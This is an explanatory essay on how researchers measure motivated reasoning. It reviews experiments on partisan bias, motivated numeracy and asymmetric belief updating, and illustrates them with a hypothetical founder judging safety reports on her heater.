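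The founder's starting beliefs may come from a wish. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, the political scientist Andrew Little models people who want to reach a particular conclusion and adjust other beliefs to fit it. Someone who wants to think well of a politician may come to think badly of the newspapers that criticise him. Similarly, the founder may have decided that the laboratory is careless so that she could keep thinking of herself as a careful engineer. Her response to the autumn report might then follow correctly from her low opinion of the laboratory, and the motivated reasoning would have happened when she formed that opinion. An investigator should ask when she began to distrust the laboratory and what had happened by then. If a colleague had caught the laboratory mixing up samples in June, she had a reason for distrust that did not depend on the autumn result.

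### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that we cannot judge whether someone changed her mind correctly without knowing how she interpreted the evidence. They therefore vary the order in which people learn things. A perfect Bayesian should end with the same belief whatever the order. But if one piece of information gives someone a motive, it can distort only how she interprets what she reads afterwards.

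In their first experiment, Little and Nunnari showed participants real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants learned which party's politicians tended to back a proposition and read reasons for or against it, with both the party and the order randomised. They found reasons more persuasive when these agreed with their earlier opinion or their own party's position, much as the students had in 1979. An endorsement from their own party affected how they said they would vote more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But the endorsement had no greater effect when it came before the reasons than when it came after them, as we would expect if participants simply trusted their party's judgement.

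The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who had to argue in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Everyone had seen the same information by the end, so the extra difference came from reading it knowing which side they would have to defend.

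Order can also affect beliefs because people remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the party or the assigned side first or last. But the test detects only motives that arise during the experiment, so their first result shows less than it might seem to. A loyal party member who guessed her party's position from the description of a proposition would have had her motive from the start in either order. Before reading either report, the founder likewise already wanted to launch.

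### What to measure before the evidence arrives

To find out whether the founder's starting beliefs explain her response, an investigator needs to know what she believed before she learned the result. If the investigator asks her afterwards, the wish that influenced how she read the report could just as easily influence how she describes her earlier beliefs.

Tappin and Gadsby recommend measuring how firmly people hold a prior as well as the prior itself. Suppose she says that 5 per cent of her heaters overheat. If she bases this on one failure among 20 units, and the laboratory then reports three failures among ten comparable units, the combined figure is 4 in 30, or 13 per cent. If she bases it on 20 failures among 400 units, the combined figure is 23 in 410, or less than 6 per cent. The same report should more than double her estimate in the first case and hardly change it in the second.

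The investigator should also ask her how often she thinks the laboratory would fail a faulty design and how often it would fail a sound one. These two figures are more useful than a general rating of trust out of ten, because she may think the laboratory errs more in one direction than the other. If she says 80 and 20 per cent, a failed test should raise her probability that the design is faulty from 0.2 to 0.5, and her opinion of the laboratory cannot explain her staying at 0.2. If she says 80 and 60 per cent, a failed test should raise it only to 0.25.

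Her second answer would also give her a good reason to treat the two reports differently. If a laboratory is so strict that it fails 60 per cent of sound designs, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. A pass is twice as probable if the heater is sound than if it is faulty (40/20), while a failure is only 1.3 times as probable if the heater is faulty than if it is sound (80/60). Someone who honestly believed this could take the spring report more seriously than the autumn one without preferring either result.

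She might trust the laboratory but still consider a particular result weak evidence, for example because she thinks ten units are too few to test. The investigator should therefore describe the planned test and ask her how probable each possible result would be if the heater were faulty, and if it were sound. Dividing the first answer by the second gives her likelihood ratio for that result. Alternatively, the experimenter can avoid relying on her interpretation by fixing and announcing the reliability of the evidence, so that the correct change of belief is the same for everyone.

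In most real cases, nobody asked these questions in time. The investigator must then look for evidence of the founder's earlier beliefs in what she wrote and did. If she quoted the spring result to investors as proof that the heater was safe, she can hardly claim she had always thought the laboratory's tests were worthless, though she may have thought they were too strict. Engineers with similar experience and no stake in the launch can also give estimates before they hear the result. If their estimates are close to what she now says she believed, her account is more believable.

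## Measuring with the same evidence and the answer reversed

The founder's two reports differ in their evidence as well as their conclusions. The laboratory tested a prototype in the spring and ten later units in the autumn, so even someone with no stake in the launch might trust one report more than the other. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing the evidence themselves. In a reversed-answer design, they give participants evidence of the same quality and vary only whether it favours the conclusion the participants like.

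### How the design works

An investigator could test people in the founder's position like this:

1. Write one item, such as a one-page report on how a laboratory tested a new heater.
2. Make a second version that reverses the conclusion and changes nothing else, so that one version finds the heater safe and the other finds it dangerous.
3. Recruit people who would welcome each conclusion, such as the founder's employees and a competitor's employees.
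4. Decide at random which version each person reads.
5. Ask everyone how well the laboratory carried out the test, and compare the average ratings.

If the item has a right answer, the investigator can count how many people in each group find it instead of asking for ratings.

The figures in this table are invented:

| Average rating of the test, from 1 to 7 (invented) | Version that finds the heater safe | Version that finds it dangerous | Difference |
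|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's employees | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Competitor's employees | 4.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The bias score is the difference between the two differences:

bias score = (5.5 − 3.5) − (4.0 − 5.0) = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

The score would have been 0 if reversing the conclusion had affected both groups the same way. Welcome versions had an average advantage of 1.5 points over unwelcome ones, which is half the score.

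The second subtraction corrects for the possibility that one version may be more believable to everybody. Most heaters on sale are safe, so all readers might rate the reassuring version half a point higher. That half point is in both rows of the table, so subtracting one row from the other removes it.

However, the score does not show which group was biased, so it is worth including a neutral group when one is available. If engineers with no stake in the heater rate the reassuring version one point lower than the alarming one, the competitor's employees agree with them exactly, and the founder's employees account for all 3 points. If the engineers rate the two versions equally, both groups are biased towards the version they like.

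Because chance decided who read which version, the readers of one version are unlikely to have simply been more careful. Both versions described the same method, so its quality cannot explain the gap. If the groups are large enough, a score well above 0 shows that people judged the same work differently depending on what it found, and that the direction of the difference depended on which side they were on. It does not show that a wish was responsible, because the founder's employees probably also started with a higher opinion of the heater.

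In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) trace the reasoning behind the design to a principle from rational choice theory, that irrelevant changes in how information is presented should not affect a judgement. They accept that researchers can rarely rule out prior beliefs completely, so they recommend matching the versions in every respect except the conclusion and asking participants to judge the quality of the evidence, not whether they now believe its conclusion.

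### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

Most experiments of this kind have been about American politics, where each side accuses the other of bias. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, and supporters of each party thought the other party's supporters were considerably more biased than their own.

To find out who was right, they combined 51 experiments with 18,815 participants. In 24 of these, the researchers had varied the content of the evidence, as Lord and colleagues did with their death-penalty studies. In the other 27, the researchers had kept the content the same and varied whom it was attributed to. In a 2003 experiment by Cohen, for example, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy better when they were told that most members of Congress from their own party supported it.

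Ditto and colleagues expressed each result as a correlation, which is 0 if people rate welcome and unwelcome versions equally and 1 if their preference for welcome ones is as strong as it can be. The average was 0.245, roughly what we would see if 62 per cent of welcome versions and 38 per cent of unwelcome ones fell in the top half of ratings. The average was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and the difference was not statistically significant.

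Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true size of the effect, measured as a correlation, could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.49, depending on the experiment. The average was 0.27 in published experiments but only 0.14 in the nine unpublished ones, so someone who read only the published work would probably overestimate the bias.

In *False Equivalence*, a critique printed alongside the analysis, Baron and Jost (2019) argued that equal scores do not show that the two sides are equally biased. The original researchers had chosen their issues, procedures and materials for purposes other than comparing liberals with conservatives, and Baron and Jost thought these choices made equal scores more likely. They also objected that the experiments might have measured rational Bayesian updating rather than bias.

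Ditto, Clark and colleagues (2019) replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered a wide variety of issues at the centre of political conflict and compared the two sides fairly.

The choice of materials could matter. Suppose the founder's employees would lose their jobs if the heater failed, while the competitor's employees would only get a small bonus. If both groups had the same score, the competitor's employees would seem more easily biased, since they had much less at stake.

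Separate scores for each side are also affected by what both sides find believable. In one of the 51 experiments, MacCoun and Paletz used a study of gun control. The correlation was 0.27 for liberals and −0.25 for conservatives, which means that conservatives also gave better ratings to the version that suited liberals. Perhaps everyone found that version more plausible, which would have made liberals look biased and conservatives look biased against themselves. The correlation for both groups together was only 0.01. These shared leanings may cancel out over many topics, but only if they favour each side about equally often, and nobody selected the 51 experiments to ensure this.

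The analysis is good evidence that both liberals and conservatives judge welcome information more favorably, but weaker evidence that they do so to the same degree. It also covers only how people evaluate information they are given. People can be biased in what they choose to read and what they remember, and the two sides might differ there.

### Does skill with numbers make the bias worse?

In 2017, Kahan and three colleagues reported an experiment in which people who were good with numbers were more biased, even about numerical evidence. Yu and Opfer (2024) describe the experiment and try to repeat it in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

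Kahan's participants saw a table of invented results and had to say what it showed. In one version, the table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns:

| | Cities where crime increased | Cities where crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban (223 out of 298) and 84 per cent of the cities without one (107 out of 128), so the cities with a ban did better. The ban can seem to have made things worse because 223 is more than 107, but many more cities had a ban. The experimenters reversed the answer by swapping only the column headings. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether a new skin cream helped or worsened a rash, a question meant to be free of politics.

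When the table was about skin cream, people who scored higher on a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, were more often right, whatever their politics. When it was about guns, higher numeracy helped only if the right answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. On their account, people use their skill selectively. For example, a numerate supporter of gun control has a reason to work out the percentages if the table seems at first glance to show that the ban failed, but she can stop there if it seems to show that the ban succeeded.

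This result was discouraging because it implied that teaching people mathematics might drive them further apart. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. In 2021, Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 participants, after publishing their analysis plan, and found no general tendency for political differences to grow with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand also found none in a large American sample in 2023, although an Australian study of climate risks did find one.

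Yu and Opfer gave the task to 1,000 Americans in 2021. Half saw the numbers in a table and half saw them as shaded lines, which the experimenters hoped would make the proportions easier to compare. The lines did help, raising accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent. But numeracy did not significantly increase the effect of politics on the gun question relative to the skin-cream question. (Yu and Opfer preregistered their study too, but only after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants.)

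A result that is not significant does not rule out an effect, so Yu and Opfer also calculated a Bayes factor. This is the ratio of how probable the data are if numeracy changes the effect of politics from one question to another to how probable they are if it does not. The ratio was 1.66, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 62 per cent (1.66/2.66). Yu and Opfer say that they failed to replicate motivated numeracy, but their data are very weak evidence for it.

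Even that may be too generous, because the calculation counted any change in the effect of politics, including one in the wrong direction. When Yu and Opfer analysed each table separately, they found a significant interaction in only one of the two gun tables, the one that showed crime increasing. Kahan's theory predicts that conservatives' advantage on that table should be larger among more numerate people, but the estimated advantage was smaller.

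The experiment also may not have been a fair test. Overall, participants did no better than chance. More numerate people did better when the right answer was "increase" but worse when it was "decrease", even on the question about skin cream. If numeracy did not reliably help people with a neutral question, the experiment could hardly show whether they withheld that skill on a political one. Persson's larger replication is therefore more informative.

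In an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer looked at what participants had believed about guns or skin cream before seeing any numbers. Political outlook was a poor guide to beliefs about guns, with a correlation of only 0.24 between being conservative and believing that gun control increases crime. When they used prior belief in place of politics, they found the pattern that Kahan had described, in which numeracy helped more when the data agreed with what people already thought. But the same happened with skin cream. Most participants had leaned one way or the other about the cream too, with 57 per cent expecting it to make a rash worse and 38 per cent expecting the opposite.

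Presumably few people badly wanted an imaginary skin cream to fail, so the pattern, if it is real, probably has more to do with prior beliefs than with political loyalty. A numerate person might check her arithmetic only when a result surprises her, whether or not she cares about the answer.

### Separating party from prior belief

In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) tested a broader version of Kahan's idea, that people use careful thinking to defend their political identity. If this is right, giving people more time to think about an argument should increase the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

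Bago and colleagues took real arguments about climate change from a website and prepared a version of each for and against the view that humans are causing dangerous warming. They recruited 2,273 Americans for two experiments. Each person read three arguments on each side, never both versions of the same one, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Some had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which made it difficult to think. Others had no time limit.

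The experimenters also asked participants which party they preferred and whether they believed that humans were changing the climate. The answers were related, but most people in both parties accepted that humans were responsible, so the experimenters could compare Republicans who accepted this with Republicans who did not.

In a pilot study, people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were more divided by party over the arguments. That result alone would support Kahan, but the link with party disappeared once Bago and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs. Similarly, in the main experiments, time to think increased the effect of prior belief but did not significantly increase the effect of party.

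The change came from responses to arguments against human-caused climate change. With time to think, people who accepted human-caused climate change agreed with these arguments about 8 points less than similar people under time pressure, while those who denied it agreed 10 to 13 points more. Among Republicans, those who accepted it agreed about 6 points less when they had time to think, and those who denied it agreed about 14 points more. Neither party loyalty nor respect for the scientific consensus would explain both changes. Thinking time made no significant difference to agreement with arguments for human-caused climate change, perhaps because participants had heard them before and already made up their minds about them.

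After the experimenters took prior beliefs into account, party still had some effect on how much people agreed with the arguments. In the second experiment, the effect just missed statistical significance. More thinking did not strengthen the effect. A motive could therefore still be influencing people's first reactions.

Party loyalty could also have influenced the prior beliefs. If some Republicans doubt climate change because their party does, statistically controlling for that doubt removes part of the effect of party loyalty. Bago and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they cannot tell from their data whether people were honestly trying to judge an argument or trying to rationalise an existing belief. They prefer the first explanation because it is simpler and fits how people reason about uncontroversial subjects. Critics of motivated explanations made much the same argument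 in the 1970s.

Bago and colleagues do offer some indirect evidence that people were not defending their beliefs. Thinking time strengthened the effect of prior belief most for unfamiliar arguments. If people were defending their beliefs, Bago and colleagues would expect it to do so most for familiar arguments, because beliefs about those are presumably firmer. But this evidence is not strong, since someone who has often heard an argument may have a rebuttal ready and need no extra time to defend her belief.

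Two features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret. The time limit was 28 seconds, about as long as people in a pretest needed just to read an argument, so some hurried participants may not have finished reading. The two versions of each argument also cited different facts, so they were less closely matched than a table with its headings swapped. Ditto and colleagues left experiments with loosely matched essays out of their analysis for this reason. The mismatch affects the comparison between hurried and unhurried readers less, because both groups read the same texts.

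### Giving one person both versions

In the experiments described so far, each participant saw only one version of an item, so the bias score described a group. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) gave every participant both versions and calculated a score for each person. They ran two studies in the United Kingdom, with 556 and 1,198 people.

Participants first said whether they supported stricter rules on carbon dioxide emissions. They then read two tables like Kahan's. One showed that such rules reduced emissions. The other used different numbers to show that the rules increased emissions by the same margin. For each table, participants chose an answer from 1 (the rules increase emissions) to 6 (the rules reduce emissions). Answers of 4 to 6 were correct for the table showing a reduction, and answers of 1 to 3 were correct for the table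 showing an increase.

If someone treats both tables alike, her answer on the first should be as close to 6 as her answer on the second is to 1, so the two should add up to 7. The directional bias score is the sum of the two answers minus 7. It is positive if she leans towards thinking the rules work, and negative if she leans towards thinking they don't. The absolute bias score is the same number without its sign.

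| | Answer when the rules work | Answer when the rules backfire | Directional score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed and right | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards the rules | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Leans against the rules | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Even-handed and wrong | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute score doesn't measure how many mistakes someone makes. The second and third people in the table got both answers right and still have a score of 2, and the last person got both wrong and has a score of 0. Measuring how often people were wrong requires counting their wrong answers, and in these studies participants misread each table between 42 and 56 per cent of the time.

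Hutmacher and colleagues measure motivated reasoning as the correlation between people's attitudes and their directional scores. They found it in both studies, but the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.11, so attitudes accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores. An earlier study about mask mandates used the same design and found a correlation of 0.34, so the strength of the link depends on the topic.

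More numerate people had lower absolute scores, but numeracy did not significantly change the link between attitude and directional score. The Bayes factor for such a change was inconclusive in the first study. In the second, larger study, it moderately favoured no change, providing the positive evidence against motivated numeracy that Yu and Opfer's experiment did not. Difficulty with percentages seems to have caused most mistakes with these tables, and wanting a particular answer seems to have added a little to them.

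With only one pair of tables, a person's score is mostly noise. Participants had average absolute scores of 1.5 and 1.6, not much lower than the 1.9 or so expected from someone who picked both answers by rolling a die. To diagnose the founder, an investigator would have to give her many pairs. Chance would typically shift a guesser's directional score by about 2.4 points on one pair, but would shift the average over 20 pairs by only about 0.5. The investigator would also need to spread the pairs out among other reports, so that the founder did not notice the pattern and make her answers consistent on purpose.

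The reports should cover several of her own products and several of her competitors', with matching descriptions of the laboratory tests. Before she reads them, the investigator should ask what she already believes about each product. The investigator can then calculate how much higher she rates favourable than unfavourable reports on her own products, and subtract the same figure for her competitors' products. This gives a difference of differences for her alone. If the comparison includes only products about which she gave the same answers, and she still finds tests of her own products more convincing when they pass and tests of her competitors' products more convincing when they fail, her stated starting beliefs cannot explain it.

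## Measuring when the correct change of belief is known

The reversed-answer design can show that the founder treats welcome reports better than unwelcome ones, but not how much either kind should have changed her mind. Experimenters can work that out if they set the evidence's reliability and tell participants what it is. They ask a participant for a probability, present a piece of news, ask again, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule requires.

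Researchers measure changes in belief because it is hard to tell from a belief alone how someone reached it. In a well-known survey, 88 per cent of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Although this looks like vanity, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues point out in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011) that honest reasoning could produce a similar result. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe and that only unsafe drivers have accidents. Out of 100 drivers, 50 are unsafe, and suppose 25 of those have had an accident. The 75 who have not had one cannot tell which kind they are, but 50 of them are safe, so each should think it 67 per cent likely that she is safe. Three-quarters of drivers would then rationally believe that they were probably in the safer half.

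### The updating regression

In a typical experiment, people take a quiz and state the probability that they scored in the top half. Each then receives a signal, a message that says "top half" or "bottom half" and is correct 75 per cent of the time. People in the top half are three times as likely to get the "top half" message as people in the bottom half (75/25), so that message has a likelihood ratio of 3. The "bottom half" message has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

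Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which lets researchers estimate how much weight people give to each part:

after good news: posterior log-odds = *d* × prior log-odds + *g* × log likelihood ratio

after bad news: posterior log-odds = *d* × prior log-odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

With these signals, the log likelihood ratio is about 1.1 for good news and −1.1 for bad news. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, *d*, *g* and *b* all equal 1. If *d* is below 1, the person gives too little weight to her prior beliefs, as in base-rate neglect. If *g* and *b* are both below 1, she responds too little to the news. If they are also equal, this error favours neither answer, and researchers usually treat it as unmotivated. If *g* is larger than *b*, she responds more strongly to welcome evidence than to equally strong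 unwelcome evidence, which is called asymmetric updating.

Someone who starts at 0.5 has prior log-odds of 0, so *d* makes no difference to her first answer. If her *g* is 0.6, good news raises her log-odds to 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, which is odds of about 1.93 to 1, or a probability of 0.66. The last column of the table assumes that *d* is 1.

| | *g* | *b* | After good news | After bad news | After one of each |
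|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Responds too little | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Updates asymmetrically | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The third person also responds too little to both kinds of news, so an investigator who saw only her response to the good news might call her cautious. But the last column shows that she is not just cautious, because one message of each kind should leave her where she began, and she ends up at 0.61.

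The same arithmetic applies to the founder. She starts 80 per cent sure that her heater is sound, and a failed test should bring her down to 50 per cent. If she comes down only to 65 per cent, her *b* is about 0.55. That could be ordinary caution, which we can check by seeing how she responds to a pass. If her *g* is also 0.55, a pass would take her up to about 90 per cent instead of the correct 94.

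### Evidence for asymmetric updating

Mobius and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind online, at a large American university. Students had four minutes to answer up to 30 questions from an IQ test. They then received four independent signals, each 75 per cent accurate, about whether they had scored in the top half. To make the accuracy easy to understand, the experimenters said that each message came from either "Wise Bob", a robot that always told the truth, or "Joke Bob", a robot that answered at random.

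The students also had a financial reason to be honest. Each named the probability *x* at which she would be indifferent between winning $3 if she was in the top half and winning $3 with probability *x*. A computer then drew a number at random. If it was higher than *x*, she won $3 with the probability drawn. Otherwise, she won $3 if she was in the top half. A student who thought her chance of being in the top half was 60 per cent but said 80 would lose out if the computer drew 70, because she would give up a 70 per cent chance of winning for one she believed was 60 per cent.

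The main analysis covers 656 students. They gave nearly full weight to their prior beliefs (*d* was 0.92), but much less to good news (*g* was 0.37) and bad news (*b* was 0.30). A student who began at 0.5 would have moved to about 0.60 after good news and 0.42 after bad news, where Bayes' rule requires 0.75 and 0.25. The gap between *g* and *b* was statistically significant. Among the 224 students who received two good and two bad signals, and so should have ended where they started, confidence rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

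Mobius and colleagues had left out students who ever changed their minds in the wrong direction (25 per cent of the sample) or never changed them (13 per cent). Including them lowered *g* to 0.26 and *b* to 0.21, but the gap between the two remained significant. Students who did well on the IQ test were just as biased as those who did badly, which counts against the idea that the bias comes from poor reasoning ability.

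Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and looks. After good news, people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the signal was, and their answers became much harder to predict. This differs from a low *b*, because someone whose answers are erratic may overreact to one piece of bad news and ignore the next. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the signal made no difference.

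Mobius and colleagues also tried a neutral version. A month after the quiz, some of the students returned to estimate whether a robot had scored in the top half. Each robot's starting probability was close to the student's own confidence after the quiz, and the signals were as accurate as before. These are the estimates for students who saw the same sequence of signals both times:

| | *g* | *b* | Difference |
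|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, after exclusions | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Robot's score, after exclusions | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Own score, everyone | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Robot's score, everyone | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

After the exclusions, students responded about twice as strongly to news about the robot as to news about themselves. Mobius and colleagues conclude that the students' caution about their own news was motivated. In their model, a person enjoys thinking that she is clever but also has to make decisions that depend on whether she is. If she only overweighted good news, her confidence would sometimes rise high enough to cause a serious mistake, such as choosing a career she is unsuited to. Responding less to both good and bad news keeps her confidence from swinging so far. On this view, someone whose *g* and *b* are equally low may still be protecting herself, and one has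 to check how she responds to neutral news before concluding that her caution is unmotivated.

The robot task is weak evidence that the *asymmetry* was motivated, however. The ratio of *g* to *b* was closer to one when the news concerned a robot, but the absolute difference between them was the same. With everyone included, students weighted good news about the robot significantly more than bad news, and they had no obvious reason to want a robot to be clever. Judging by the numbers of updates, the first two rows also rest on only 20 students and the last two on 60. The version of *Managing Self-Confidence* published in *Management Science* in 2022 still describes both biases as much less pronounced in the neutral task.

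### Evidence against it

Alexander Coutts suspected that one neutral task was too few. In *Good news and bad news are still news* (2018), Coutts asked 326 participants at New York University to judge the probability of four events. Two depended on rolls of virtual dice, one on historical temperatures, and one on how the participant's score in a maths and verbal quiz compared with others' scores. Participants stated a probability for each event, then restated it after each of three signals that were accurate two-thirds of the time. Coutts also gave some participants, chosen at random, an $80 stake in an event's outcome, so that news about the dice could also be good or bad.

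Participants again responded too little to signals, often because they did not change their answer at all. But they gave more weight to signals that an event had not happened than to signals that it had, the reverse of what Mobius and colleagues found. This asymmetry was similar whether the event concerned their own abilities, their money or nothing they cared about. On average, their final probabilities were still close to what Bayes' rule would give.

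In Coutts's study, updating looked about as asymmetric in the dice task as when participants judged their own quiz performance. It looked less asymmetric when they judged someone else's quiz performance, so comparing only the two quiz tasks might have led him to attribute the difference to hurt pride. Coutts also found that people who had received mostly negative signals gave more weight to negative ones. He calls this a new kind of confirmation bias, and it could lead researchers to mistake the effect of a run of bad luck for a pessimistic motive.

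Other results are just as divided. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) lists three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad, including those by Mobius and colleagues and by Eil and Rao. It also lists five that did not support this, including Coutts's. In one of the five, by Seda Ertac, people gave more weight to bad news about their own performance. In another, Kai Barron made £10 depend on which balls came out of an urn and found that participants gave no extra weight to good news.

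### Why the findings conflict

Motivated reasoning is hard to detect partly because ordinary caution has a much larger effect on people's answers. In the main estimates by Mobius and colleagues, a student starting at 0.5 moves about 10 percentage points after good news and 8 after bad news. The asymmetry is 2 points, while both movements are at least 15 points smaller than Bayes' rule requires. Thaler argues that when unmotivated errors outweigh motivated ones, as they do here, experiments often lack the statistical power to detect the motive. A null result may then mean only that the study was too small or its measurements too noisy.

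The size of the unmotivated error also depends on the strength of the signal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports a preregistered experiment in which people responded too little to strong signals and too much to weak ones. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice their actual strength. A *g* above 1 therefore does not prove wishful thinking, and comparing *g* with *b* is fair only if good and bad news are equally strong. If a laboratory is so strict that a pass is stronger evidence than a failure, for example, someone who overreacts to weak signals might seem to exaggerate bad news, whatever she wanted to hear.

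People might also be less willing to flatter themselves when they are about to find out the truth. *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution* suggests this after reviewing the instructions economists gave participants in earlier experiments. In some experiments, participants could expect to learn their true rank at the end of the session, and the others did not control what participants expected. A laboratory experiment then varied this expectation. According to a dissertation on *the evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, participants updated optimistically about their rank when they did not expect to learn it soon, and neutrally when they were about to. This could explain some of the null results about ability, but not why Coutts's participants updated asymmetrically about dice.

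People may also differ in ways that averages don't show. In a later study, Thaler found that only men systematically reasoned towards the belief that they had performed well, while women on average followed Bayes' rule. If this holds generally, an experiment's result depends partly on its mix of men and women. But Mobius and colleagues found that women responded less than men to both good and bad news, with no significant difference between the sexes in how asymmetric their responses were.

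Not every motive favours the flattering answer, since some people may dislike uncertainty more than they dislike a low score. Huang and Leung (2023), in *Risk attitude and belief updating*, asked 74 people whether they had scored in the top half of a reasoning test and another 74 whether a random number assigned to them was in the top half. Everyone received six signals that were 60 per cent accurate. People who were more averse to risk changed their beliefs more than others when the news was about their own score, but less than others when it was about the number. Huang and Leung suggest this is because people get satisfaction from settling a question about themselves. That would raise *g* and *b* together, so a researcher who looked only at the difference between them would not detect the motive.

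Finally, most of these experiments end within an hour or so, and the bias may take longer to appear. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on what people believed about themselves. Negative feedback changed their beliefs at first, but the effect faded, and people were also worse at recalling negative feedback. Zimmermann could not detect any difference between people who reported their beliefs immediately and people who waited 15 minutes, and the estimated gaps were smaller than their standard errors. The contrast between positive and negative feedback appeared only in people he asked again a month later.

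So the founder might respond correctly to the autumn report at first, but think the heater safe again by the time of the launch. An investigator who measured only her first reaction would miss this. It would help to ask her some weeks later what the spring and autumn reports had said, before she rereads them. She could be expected to forget some details of both, but it would need an explanation if she had forgotten only the failures.

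### News from which nobody should learn anything

Thaler gave people messages that should not change their beliefs at all, so that the ordinary tendency to respond too little to evidence could not hide the effect of motive.

One of Thaler's questions concerned murder and manslaughter under President Obama. Participants read that the rate in 2008, before Obama took office, was 54 per million Americans, and guessed the rate in 2016. Thaler asked for their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Suppose that a Republican guesses 56. She then reads that the answer is greater than 56. This message comes either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is to be from True News.

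Imagine 100 such cases, with each source sending half of the messages. Because 56 is her median, she should expect the truth to be above it in half of the cases for each source:

| | Truth is above 56 | Truth is below 56 |
|---|---|---|
| **True News** | 25 messages say "greater" | 25 messages say "less" |
| **Fake News** | 25 messages say "less" | 25 messages say "greater" |

Of the 50 messages that say "greater", 25 are from True News, so she should put the probability at 0.5. The same goes for the 50 messages that say "less". The likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases, so she has learned nothing about the source.

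Thaler writes the possible effect of a motive as an extra term:

log-odds that the source is truthful = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio + *φ* × pull of the motive

The pull is positive if she would like the message to be true and negative if she would not. Her susceptibility, *φ*, is 0 if she follows Bayes' rule and above 0 if she is a motivated reasoner, who acts as though she had received an extra signal in favour of what she wants to believe. The log likelihood ratio is 0, so multiplying it by a *g* or *b* of any size still gives 0. Putting too much or too little weight on the prior would change her trust in both messages equally. So if she trusts "greater" more than "less", neither caution nor base-rate neglect can explain the difference.

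The design also accounts for different starting beliefs. A Democrat who guesses 50 sees a message about 50, and a Republican who guesses 56 sees one about 56, so neither has reason to find the message surprising.

### What Thaler found

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. After he removed people who failed attention and comprehension checks, he had 987 American participants, of whom 627 preferred the Democratic Party and 270 the Republican Party. Better answers gave them a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. The political questions covered nine topics:

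- crime under Obama
- upward mobility
- racial discrimination in hiring
- boys' and girls' ability in maths
- refugees and violent crime
- the scientific consensus on climate change
- gun laws and homicide
- the political leanings of the media
- which party's supporters had done better in the experiment

A tenth question was about how well each participant had done compared with others. Participants also answered neutral questions, such as one about the latitude of the centre of the United States.

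On the political topics, participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News than messages against it (standard error 0.6). The difference was significant for eight of the nine topics taken separately, and participants also trusted favourable messages about their own performance more than unfavourable ones. They trusted messages on neutral topics about 4 points less than welcome political messages and 5 points more than unwelcome ones. The gap between welcome and unwelcome political messages grew with partisanship, from about 4 points for someone who rated the two parties equally to about 14 for someone who rated them as far apart as possible.

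A 9-point gap is moderate. Participants' average trust in the political messages was 57 per cent, so answers averaged about 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones. If we treat these averages as one person's answers, the motive had the same effect as an extra signal with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the welcome direction. By comparison, a signal that is 75 per cent accurate has a ratio of 3. Good evidence could easily outweigh a motive of this size, and Thaler expects that precise information would bring motivated reasoners closer together.

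Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. This follows from the design. The murder rate in 2016 was 53 per million. If a Republican had guessed 56, True News would tell her the answer was less than her guess, and Fake News would tell her it was greater. If a wish to think badly of Obama's record had helped push her guess too high, she would find the false message more attractive.

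Half of the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow it when it favoured their party, and also when it pushed them further from the average guess. Messages that carried no information therefore moved people's guesses further apart. These differences disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much participants trusted each message, so the bias seems to have worked through trust in the source.

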